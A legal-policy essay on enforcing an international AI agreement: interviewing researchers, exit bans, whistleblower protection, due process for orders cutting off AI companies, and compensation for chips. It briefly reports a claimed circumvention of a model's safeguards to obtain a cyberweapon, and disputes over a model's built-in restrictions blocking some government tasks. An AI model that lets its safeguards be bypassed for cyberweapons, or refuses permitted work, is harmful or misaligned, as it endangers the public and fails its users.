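Forbidden research can leave inspectors very little to find. Scher and colleagues point out that work on a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Article IX of the MIRI draft therefore lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside "high-risk" organisations, including some that used to do AI research. The interviews and job tracking would cover anyone who has worked on restricted topics or now works in "adjacent areas", even if officials do not suspect them of anything.

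The draft doesn't define "adjacent", so the number of people affected could be small or enormous. Scher and colleagues think probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI. They reach their figure of 5,000 for leading companies by adding up the 2,708 contributors named for six AI models and allowing for companies that don't publish such lists.

The table assumes that officials interview each person once a year, that a team conducts five interviews a week, and that interviewers wrongly suspect one innocent person in fifty.

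| Group | Estimated size | Teams needed | Innocent people suspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key frontier developers | Hundreds (300 used here) | 1 or 2 | 6 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 | 1,400 |
| Staff of AI hardware companies | 1 million | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Suppose 20 people are secretly doing banned research, and interviewers catch 16 of them but also wrongly flag about 2% of the innocent people they question. About one in seven suspects will be guilty if they interview 5,000 people, but only about one in ninety if they interview 70,000. Drafters should therefore limit routine interviews to people who held particular jobs at named companies, and require a specific reason for questioning anyone else.

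### Silence and lawyers

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from forcing anyone facing a criminal charge to testify against themselves. Inspectors would conduct most interviews before any charge. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had compelled the former head of the brewer Guinness to answer questions about a takeover. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain because prosecutors then used the answers at his trial. In *Salduz v. Turkey* (2008), the court held that suspects should normally have a lawyer from their first police interview.

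In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to answer any question if the answer could help convict them. The government can still compel an answer if it agrees not to use the answer, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. Chinese law forbids officials to force people to prove their own guilt, but it also requires suspects to answer investigators truthfully and gives them no right to have a lawyer present during questioning.

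An international interview adds the risk of prosecution in another country. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), a New York resident suspected of helping the Nazis refused to answer questions because Lithuania or Israel might prosecute him. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment doesn't cover fear of foreign prosecution. But it left open an exception for cases where countries adopt similar criminal laws and one collects evidence for the others. An AI agreement would create something close to that arrangement.

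### An interview in São Paulo

Suppose an engineer in São Paulo developed training methods for an American AI company until 2025 and now builds crop forecasts. Brazil has joined the agreement, and a Chinese inspector asks to interview the engineer.

Only Brazilian authorities can compel the engineer to attend an interview in Brazil, so the inspector cannot. Article IX does not say what happens if the engineer refuses. It should say that refusing a voluntary interview carries no penalty, since the threat of losing a visa or job could make the interview compulsory in practice. If the inspector has evidence of a violation, a Brazilian judge could order the engineer to testify, with the ordinary penalties for witnesses who defy a court.

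The inspector should explain what the interview is about, who will receive the record, and whether an answer could lead to prosecution in any member country. The engineer also needs to know whether talking would break a contract. The draft cancels secrecy agreements for people who report violations, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who answers routine questions, so the American company could sue the engineer for cooperating.

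Under the draft, the researcher's "home state" may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If the engineer were a Chinese citizen living in Brazil, that might mean a second Chinese official in the room. Even a Brazilian official could discourage the engineer from describing a secret Brazilian project. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq before the 2003 war. The Security Council had given them the right to private interviews, but most of the scientists they first approached would speak only with an Iraqi official present.

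Article IX calls for reports that keep sensitive information as confidential as possible, but the founders' unfiltered access would extend to the interview record. The engineer's account of an American company's methods could therefore reach the Chinese government. A safer procedure would be:

> An interview is voluntary unless a local judge orders it. The person may bring a lawyer and an interpreter. Apart from the interviewer, no government official may attend unless the person asks for one. No Party may use a compelled answer, or evidence found through it, to prosecute that person. Answering a question within the stated subject does not breach any contract. The local agency keeps the record for two years and sends the Technical Body only its findings on compliance.

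Auditors placed inside a company should follow the same rules whenever they question staff about a suspected violation. Otherwise officials could avoid the safeguards by questioning staff informally.

### Jobs and borders

Employment monitoring could require only an annual form giving a researcher's employer and job title. It would be much more intrusive if officials used the information to keep people out of work. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a law that barred former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs, partly because the ban was so broad. For the same reason, an AI regime should restrict particular projects and leave former AI researchers free to work for banks or hospitals.

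It is hard to say when the monitoring should stop. A researcher's knowledge normally goes out of date, but if a research ban succeeded, the last methods discovered before the ban would remain the best available. A government could use that argument to track people for life. Requiring it to justify monitoring each person again every three years would at least end the tracking of those who had clearly left the field.

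Article 12 of the covenant protects the right to leave any country, including one's own. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court ruled for a former rocket engineer whom Russia had denied a travel passport for years after he left his job. The court observed that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad. This applies even more to AI researchers, who can send secrets over the internet.

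China already restricts some AI researchers' travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad. By September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The number of families affected is unclear.

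A new Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September lets ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, Sinocism's English translation). The authorities must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They may withhold this information if notice could affect national security, an exception that could easily cover most cases about AI secrets.

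The law firm analysts Song and Guan (2026) read the regulation as forbidding exit bans based only on someone's job or employer, and note that it sets no fixed term for bans in technology cases. The approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to depend on a person's strategic importance rather than on any violation, so this regulation does not obviously authorise them. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), China's government says the rules target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

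The United States mostly controls who enters the country. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals visited American national laboratories more than 5,000 times in fiscal 2025, and that two Republican senators want to limit their access. American export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even if both work in the same California office.

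A state has more freedom to refuse entry to foreigners than to stop its own citizens from leaving. But once people are lawfully working in a country, the covenant entitles them to equal protection of the law. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its "China Initiative", a programme against economic espionage, after several cases against academics collapsed. The official who ended it conceded that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

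Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American laboratories can protect security by vetting people according to risk, without excluding foreigners. Officials applying Article IX should likewise choose whom to interview by what a person has worked on and can access, rather than by nationality. Otherwise, American officials would probably concentrate on Chinese researchers, and Chinese officials on Taiwanese ones.

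### Paying scientists for other work

A gentler precedent comes from the end of the Cold War. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia worried that Soviet weapons scientists, whose pay had collapsed, might sell their skills to countries such as Iran. In 1994 they opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and it paid the scientists for civilian research. Russia left in 2015, and the Center moved to Kazakhstan.

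The grants probably helped. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing, though scientists who wanted to stay in Russia may also have been more likely to apply. A related American programme was less well targeted. In 2007 congressional auditors found that more than half the scientists in the projects they examined claimed no weapons experience.

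Paying 5,000 AI researchers $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year, roughly fifteen times the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate. These grants would not satisfy top researchers, who can earn many times as much, but they could keep most of the others in permitted fields such as medical AI. Because a grant restricts nobody's rights, under the necessity test a government should offer such work before it imposes close monitoring.

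### Protecting informants

An insider can expose a project that no satellite or power meter would find, but may suffer severely for doing so. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him from Rome.

Article X of the MIRI draft protects people who report a violation in good faith and with credible information, as well as their relatives and close associates. Governments must prevent dismissal, prosecution, visa cancellation and other retaliation. They must also treat secrecy contracts as void if they would block a report, and offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel.

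The Technical Body must also guard informants' identities, but the founders' unfiltered access undermines this protection. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese laboratory, the report would go to Beijing. The draft needs an explicit exception:

> The Technical Body withholds an informant's identity, and any detail that would reveal it, from every government. If a report concerns a member of the Executive Council, that member receives it only when an inspection begins.

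Secrecy contracts are an obstacle for informants. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to give up his right to criticise the company, which later backed down. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount his case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and explain that American laws for private-sector workers mostly protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. An engineer who warned of a dangerous but legal training run might have no protection.

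California's AI law protects some safety warnings, but only those about catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees it protects, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would go further by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 its supporters proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

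American law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it does not list international bodies among the permitted recipients. Under an AI agreement, the Technical Body would share its information with China, so a prosecutor could accuse an American informant of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. To protect informants, Congress would have to add the Technical Body to the list.

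The EU's AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. Contracts cannot waive these rights. But the directive does not cover classified information, so someone who exposed a secret military AI project would have to rely on national law.

### Asylum

Refugee law covers only some informants. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), an American appeals court accepted that exposing corrupt officials can express a political opinion. An engineer who revealed a secret government project could make a similar argument. An engineer who reported a private company would have a weaker claim unless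 the government took the company's side.

The Convention also does nothing to help people leave the country. A researcher whose employer holds their passport cannot reach a border to ask for asylum, so the draft's promise of safe travel would depend on the government the researcher had accused.

Scher and colleagues recognise that refugee law may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement. Special visas would be quicker. They cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. The Refugee Convention excludes people suspected of crimes against humanity. This is another reason not to class superintelligence research as such a crime, because the insiders with the most to reveal could lose their right to protection.

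### False and bought reports

Rewards can lead informants to lie. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball", who was seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence around 2000 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, although American intelligence officers had not properly questioned him themselves. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up.

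An AI informant could have similar motives, and a company could pay someone to accuse a rival. Scher and colleagues mention paying informants but warn that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect. If a regime pays informants, it should pay a fixed sum, and only after inspectors confirm the report with evidence from another source. Asylum should depend on the danger an informant faces at home, so that making a more alarming accusation does not improve the chance of getting it.

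Governments can prosecute people who knowingly make false reports, but they should protect those who make honest mistakes. An engineer may see only part of a suspicious training run, and few would report it if they could be punished for being wrong about the rest.

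## Cutting off a company's chips, licences or customers

An informant's report can lead a government to act against a company before anyone has proved a violation. The government might stop the company's chip deliveries, cancel its licence or forbid it to serve certain customers. Any of these measures could ruin an AI company within months, even if the report turned out to be wrong.

### What a company is owed

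Due process means telling the company what it is supposed to have done, letting it answer, and having someone impartial decide. American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of this the government owes, and when. George Eldridge had lost his disability payments without a full hearing. The Supreme Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely the agency's procedure was to produce mistakes that a better one would prevent, and how much the better one would burden the government. It ruled against him. The agency had given its reasons and let him reply in writing before it stopped paying, and he could get a full hearing and back pay later.

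A company can use this test only if the government has taken something the Constitution protects, and a damaged reputation is not enough by itself. Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors for self-driving cars, met this requirement in August 2026. The Pentagon had put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which damaged its reputation and disqualified it from some government contracts and grants. Judge Garcia explained in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the two harms together trigger due process. The Pentagon should have warned Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and considered a written reply before listing it.

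A company that loses foreign customers has a weaker claim. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the US Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

European companies have somewhat firmer rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles them to be heard, see their file and receive reasons when an EU institution plans a measure against them. In *Capital Bank v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Bulgaria because its central bank had revoked a bank's licence without warning and its courts then had to accept the central bank's finding that the bank was insolvent. The Court agreed that regulators must move fast in a banking crisis, but doubted that the central bank had too little time to let the bank respond.

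### When the order may come first

A government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards if a warning would defeat the purpose. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 when officials seized a yacht under a drug law, because the owner could have sailed it away. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

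The government needs a specific reason to act without warning. In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that companies might use a warning to hide their ownership. As Garcia pointed out, the Pentagon never explained how a publicly traded company would do that, or why Hesai would start now, when it had already been on an earlier version of the list.

For an AI regime, the time a company needs to finish a forbidden training run is a good measure of urgency. The table assumes a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips working at full speed.

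| Suspected cluster | Time to finish the run | Progress during 14 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 2% of a run |
| 200 H100s | 58 days | 24% of a run |
| 2,000 H100s | 6 days | More than 2 runs |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | About 12 runs |

An agency could safely give the owner of 16 chips two weeks' notice, unless the logs showed that a run was nearly finished, but it could not safely give the owner of 10,000 chips even two days. Stopping the larger cluster before its owner can contest the order does fairly little harm, because engineers regularly save a run's progress and an innocent company could resume from the last save. An order to drop customers is much harder to undo, since they may have gone to a competitor by the time the company wins its challenge.

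### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to deny its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

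The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says such letters usually stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, and calls the breadth of this one "unprecedented".

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a rule against helping military intelligence in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald says officials feared that military intelligence users in such countries could deploy the models. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no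 basis for thinking the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Anthropic thus knew what kind of danger the government had in mind but had no evidence to respond to.

The government's supporters gave a fuller explanation in public. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the partner had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and that other public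 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

If Sacks was right, the government had good reason to act within hours. But the disagreement was mostly about facts that a neutral tester could have checked by trying the same trick on Fable 5 and the same task on GPT-5.5, and the procedure did not require anyone to do so.

Later in June, Commerce let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a release to specific trusted partners. Commerce had imposed the order and was the only body that reviewed it. It withdrew the order on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented"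 by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

By then Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, had sued, claiming a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June the company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which made the request to cancel it largely moot.

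Legion would have struggled with a due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. An AI law should therefore protect customers expressly. For example, it could give a hospital 30 days to replace a model it relies on, unless the hospital's own use was the danger.

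### Is answering a prompt an export?

Legion's better argument was that Commerce had no power over the models' ordinary users. Export law plainly covers sending a model's weights abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only the answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

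The essay in Harvard Law Review calls the government's position a "considerable stretch". Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In 2016, Commerce wrote that the ability to access a technology does not count as a release unless the technology itself is revealed. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

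Commerce could reply that people can copy a model by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that people can also work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. A government worried about distillation could also limit bulk use without cutting off someone who asks ten questions a day.

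Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory that seems more promising for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if a chatbot wrote them. This would support a ban on giving such answers to foreigners, but it would support a ban on the whole model only if the company's filters could not stop those answers. The argument for the wider ban therefore still depends on the disputed test.

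There were also exceptions for software that is already widely available and, under the separate sanctions law, for "informational materials", which overlap with the debate over whether code is speech. No court has settled these questions, so a drafter who wants to restrict remote use of a model should write that power into the statute. The American rule of November 2026 avoids the issue by requiring a licence for the chips in a data centre rather than for the model's output.

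### Drawing the line at nationality

The June order cited a rule about a limited set of countries but applied to foreigners from every country, so it barred a Canadian nurse as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Because American export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, whether a foreigner could use the models depended on having a green card, not on any evidence about that person.

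An intelligence service could get around a line based on nationality by recruiting an American, though a government might defend the line as simple and hard to evade because it would also block a front man in Canada. The order even covered foreign staff at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Nationality rules also threaten privacy, because to obey one without shutting down, a company would have to check the passport or immigration papers of every user, including Americans. Employers can also overreact to such rules. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims by the US Justice Department that its export checks had discriminated against immigrants with permission to work.

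A better rule would name the prohibited users and uses, and require identity checks only above a certain level of use. It could block a Chinese military laboratory and anyone acting for it without blocking a Chinese student in Boston. Some spies would gain access, as they would under a nationality rule, so the most dangerous capabilities would still need their own safeguards.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

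When Commerce's letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon. Its contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted them available for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use a 1950 law to force it to supply its models as essential to national defence.

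Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company under two procurement laws. Congress sends challenges under these laws to different courts, so two sets of judges ruled on the same dispute.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier with its own views about war might fail soldiers. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reports that government lawyer Eric Hamilton said at a hearing in March that the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing. Joel Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds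 to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that courts should take seriously the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March, as Fortune (2026) reported, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) goes through the *Mathews* test step by step:

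- **What the company stood to lose.** Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for government work. It put the cost at billions of dollars in 2026 alone.
- **The risk of a mistake.** The Pentagon's four-page memo said Anthropic could disable or alter its models in the middle of a war. In fact, the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version first. Anthropic could have cleared this up if anyone had asked.
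- **The government's need for speed.** The Pentagon showed no emergency. It controls when it installs new models, so worries about future versions left time for a hearing.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but objected that it had also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

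The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled the other way on the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relies on a broader definition of supply chain risk, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and found no sign of malice. On the point about installed models, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

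The second law lets the Pentagon delay notice when there is an urgent threat to national security. The majority held that the Pentagon had met its constitutional duty by explaining itself promptly and hearing Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June. The judges reasoned that an earlier reply would have made no difference, since this one had failed.

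That reasoning fits badly with the Hesai ruling. Five weeks earlier, three other judges of the same court had refused to assume that a missing hearing was harmless. Unlike Hesai, Anthropic did get a hearing of sorts, but it had to persuade the official who had already condemned it in public. Officials are much more likely to change their minds before they announce a decision than after. The urgency is also hard to see, because the two sides had been exchanging emails since December and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove the software. The Pentagon's better argument is that the country was at war, which had led the court to leave the ban in place in April.

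Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, also fears that officials could use the law to coerce contractors (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

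On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation that Lin set aside is void and the other remains in force.

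An AI regime could avoid much of this by keeping purchasing separate from enforcement. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without a trial, but it should have to prove that the supplier breached the AI rules before forbidding everyone else to trade with it.

### The ordinary trade blacklist

Most companies that the United States cuts off from technology are on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's public blacklist. Anyone sending a listed company goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce often refuses. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decide whom to list. They need "specific and articulable facts" suggesting a threat to national security or foreign policy, but they do not have to warn the company.

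The government has a good reason for secrecy here. In May 2020 it announced a rule cutting the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The rule gave manufacturers 120 days to deliver orders already in production, and Huawei used the time to stockpile chips.

A listed company can ask in writing to be removed, but removal takes a unanimous vote, while adding a company takes only a majority. One department can therefore keep a company on the list for years after the others have lost interest in keeping it there. Suppose four departments vote, and each independently has an 80% chance of favouring a proposal. A proposal to add a company, which needs three votes, would pass 82% of the time, and a proposal to remove one, which needs all four, would pass 41% of the time.

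US courts offer companies little help, because Congress exempted export controls from the law that normally lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang that the Commerce Department had listed over forced labour asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the listing. The court refused because the company had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, and it probably could not. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States usually has no constitutional rights.

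| Measure | Warning | Evidence shown to the company | Chance to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter, June 2026 | An informal request, by the government's account | None in the letter | Talks with officials afterwards |
| Pentagon designation, March 2026 | A three-day ultimatum about contract terms | A memo and supporting documents, 16 days later | In writing, afterwards |
| Entity List | None | Usually a short published explanation | A written request for removal |
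| "Chinese military company" list after *Hesai* | Required | All unclassified evidence | In writing, beforehand |

### A better cut-off order

The *Hesai* procedure should be the normal one for an AI regime, with an exception for real emergencies. Days before the June letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, based on outside testing and with protection against political favouritism. A House bill described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after catastrophic incidents. A trigger of that kind is clearer than "national security", but the developer would still need a way to show that the government had blamed the wrong model. A law could provide one like this:

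> The agency may cut off a company's chips, computing services or customers without warning only if it has specific evidence that a delay would let a violation succeed or cause serious harm. The order states the rule, the facts and what the company must do to have the order lifted. The company may reply at once. Within five days of the reply, a panel that took no part in the order decides whether to keep it, after an independent test of any disputed technical claim. The order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. In all other cases, the company receives the evidence and has 14 days to reply before the order takes effect.

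If some of the evidence is secret, the company should get at least a summary it can answer. American law does not strictly require the separate panel, since the Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that one agency may both investigate and decide. But a panel would cost little, and it would help most in a dispute as personal as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Under this clause, Commerce could still have sent its letter on 12 June, but it would have had to describe the alleged flaw, and the order would have expired on 26 June unless Commerce convinced a judge to keep it in force. A panel or judge might lift a justified order. To reduce that risk, the law could let the agency impose a narrower order in the meantime, such as one to turn off the models' hacking abilities.

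Companies in other countries need the same protection. A company in Brazil could hardly sue the Coalition Technical Body for refusing a chip sale. National agencies should therefore issue the final refusal and give their own reasons, so that a Brazilian court has a decision to review.

### Paying for chips

A fair procedure does not settle who bears the burden of an order. For example, the MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for moving clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities. Large data centres could presumably become monitored facilities where they stand, so the burden of moving would fall mostly on small owners, such as a Texas company with 24 H100s that cost it about $744,000.

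The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the US government takes private property for public use. If officials took the 24 chips for a government laboratory, they would have to pay their market price. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to hand over under a price support scheme.

Moving the chips is different, because the company would still own them and could use them over the internet. A court would probably treat the order as regulation and apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), under which courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. Owners rarely win under this test, so the Texas company might spend a good deal on transport and rent and receive no compensation.

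An order to switch the chips off might not require payment either. In 1942 the government closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment would go to more useful wartime work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or used them. But the closure was a wartime measure that lasted less than three years, and a halt on AI could last for decades.

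The cases on destroying property are harder to apply. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for them. In 2021 a federal appeals court denied compensation to people who had to destroy or surrender their bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, reasoning that the owners had always held them subject to an existing ban on machine guns. The chips in Texas carry no disease and were not banned when the company bought them, so a government would have a much weaker case for destroying them than for destroying smuggled chips.

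A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights distinguishes taking someone's property from controlling its use. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects a government that takes property to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. When a government only controls the use of property, the court treats compensation as one factor in deciding whether the owner bears an excessive burden.

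Compensation might cover property a company loses, but not its future profits. After the 1996 Dunblane school shooting, Britain banned most handguns and paid owners for those they surrendered. A gun dealer, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, also sought compensation for lost business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected its complaint in 2000 because the Convention protects what a company already owns but not its future income. An AI company would face the same problem if it sought compensation for profits from models it could no longer train.

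Governments sometimes compensate companies for losses caused by a change in policy. When Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, its constitutional court accepted the policy but held that the utilities were owed some compensation for electricity they could no longer sell and investments they had made in reliance on an earlier law. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. An AI developer that built a data centre because its government had promised to support the project could make a similar argument.

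Denmark had to pay billions of dollars in compensation after acting too fast against a coronavirus mutation. In November 2020 it ordered farmers to kill all their mink, roughly 15 million animals, then admitted that it had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds outside the affected areas.

Foreign owners may have a further remedy. Many investment treaties let a company take a government to international arbitration if the government expropriates its investment without compensation. Tribunals often require no compensation for genuine safety rules. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost its claim over California's ban on a petrol additive because the ban served a public purpose, did not discriminate and followed due process. But the tribunal said the result could differ if the government had made specific promises to the investor. A foreign data centre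 operator with written approval from Malaysia's government might point to such a promise.

A government that invokes national security can still be liable to foreign investors under an investment treaty. India cancelled a lease of satellite capacity, partly for military needs, and in *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) a tribunal accepted its security defence for 60% of the radio spectrum involved but found it liable for the rest. American and Chinese companies could not bring such claims against each other's governments, because the two countries have no investment treaty.

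| What happens to the 24 chips | US Constitution | European Convention | Typical investment treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner must move them but can keep using them | Probably no payment | Perhaps moving costs | Probably no payment |
| The government orders them off for years | Uncertain | More likely to require payment the longer it lasts | Depends on the loss and any promises |
| The government takes them for its own use | Market price | Normally an amount close to their value | Market price |
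| The government destroys chips the owner held legally | Uncertain | Normally payment | Probably payment |

Parties to an AI agreement could agree that the measures it requires do not breach their investment treaties. That would stop one party's companies from using arbitration against another party to undo the agreement, but it would be unfair to those companies unless national law compensated them instead.

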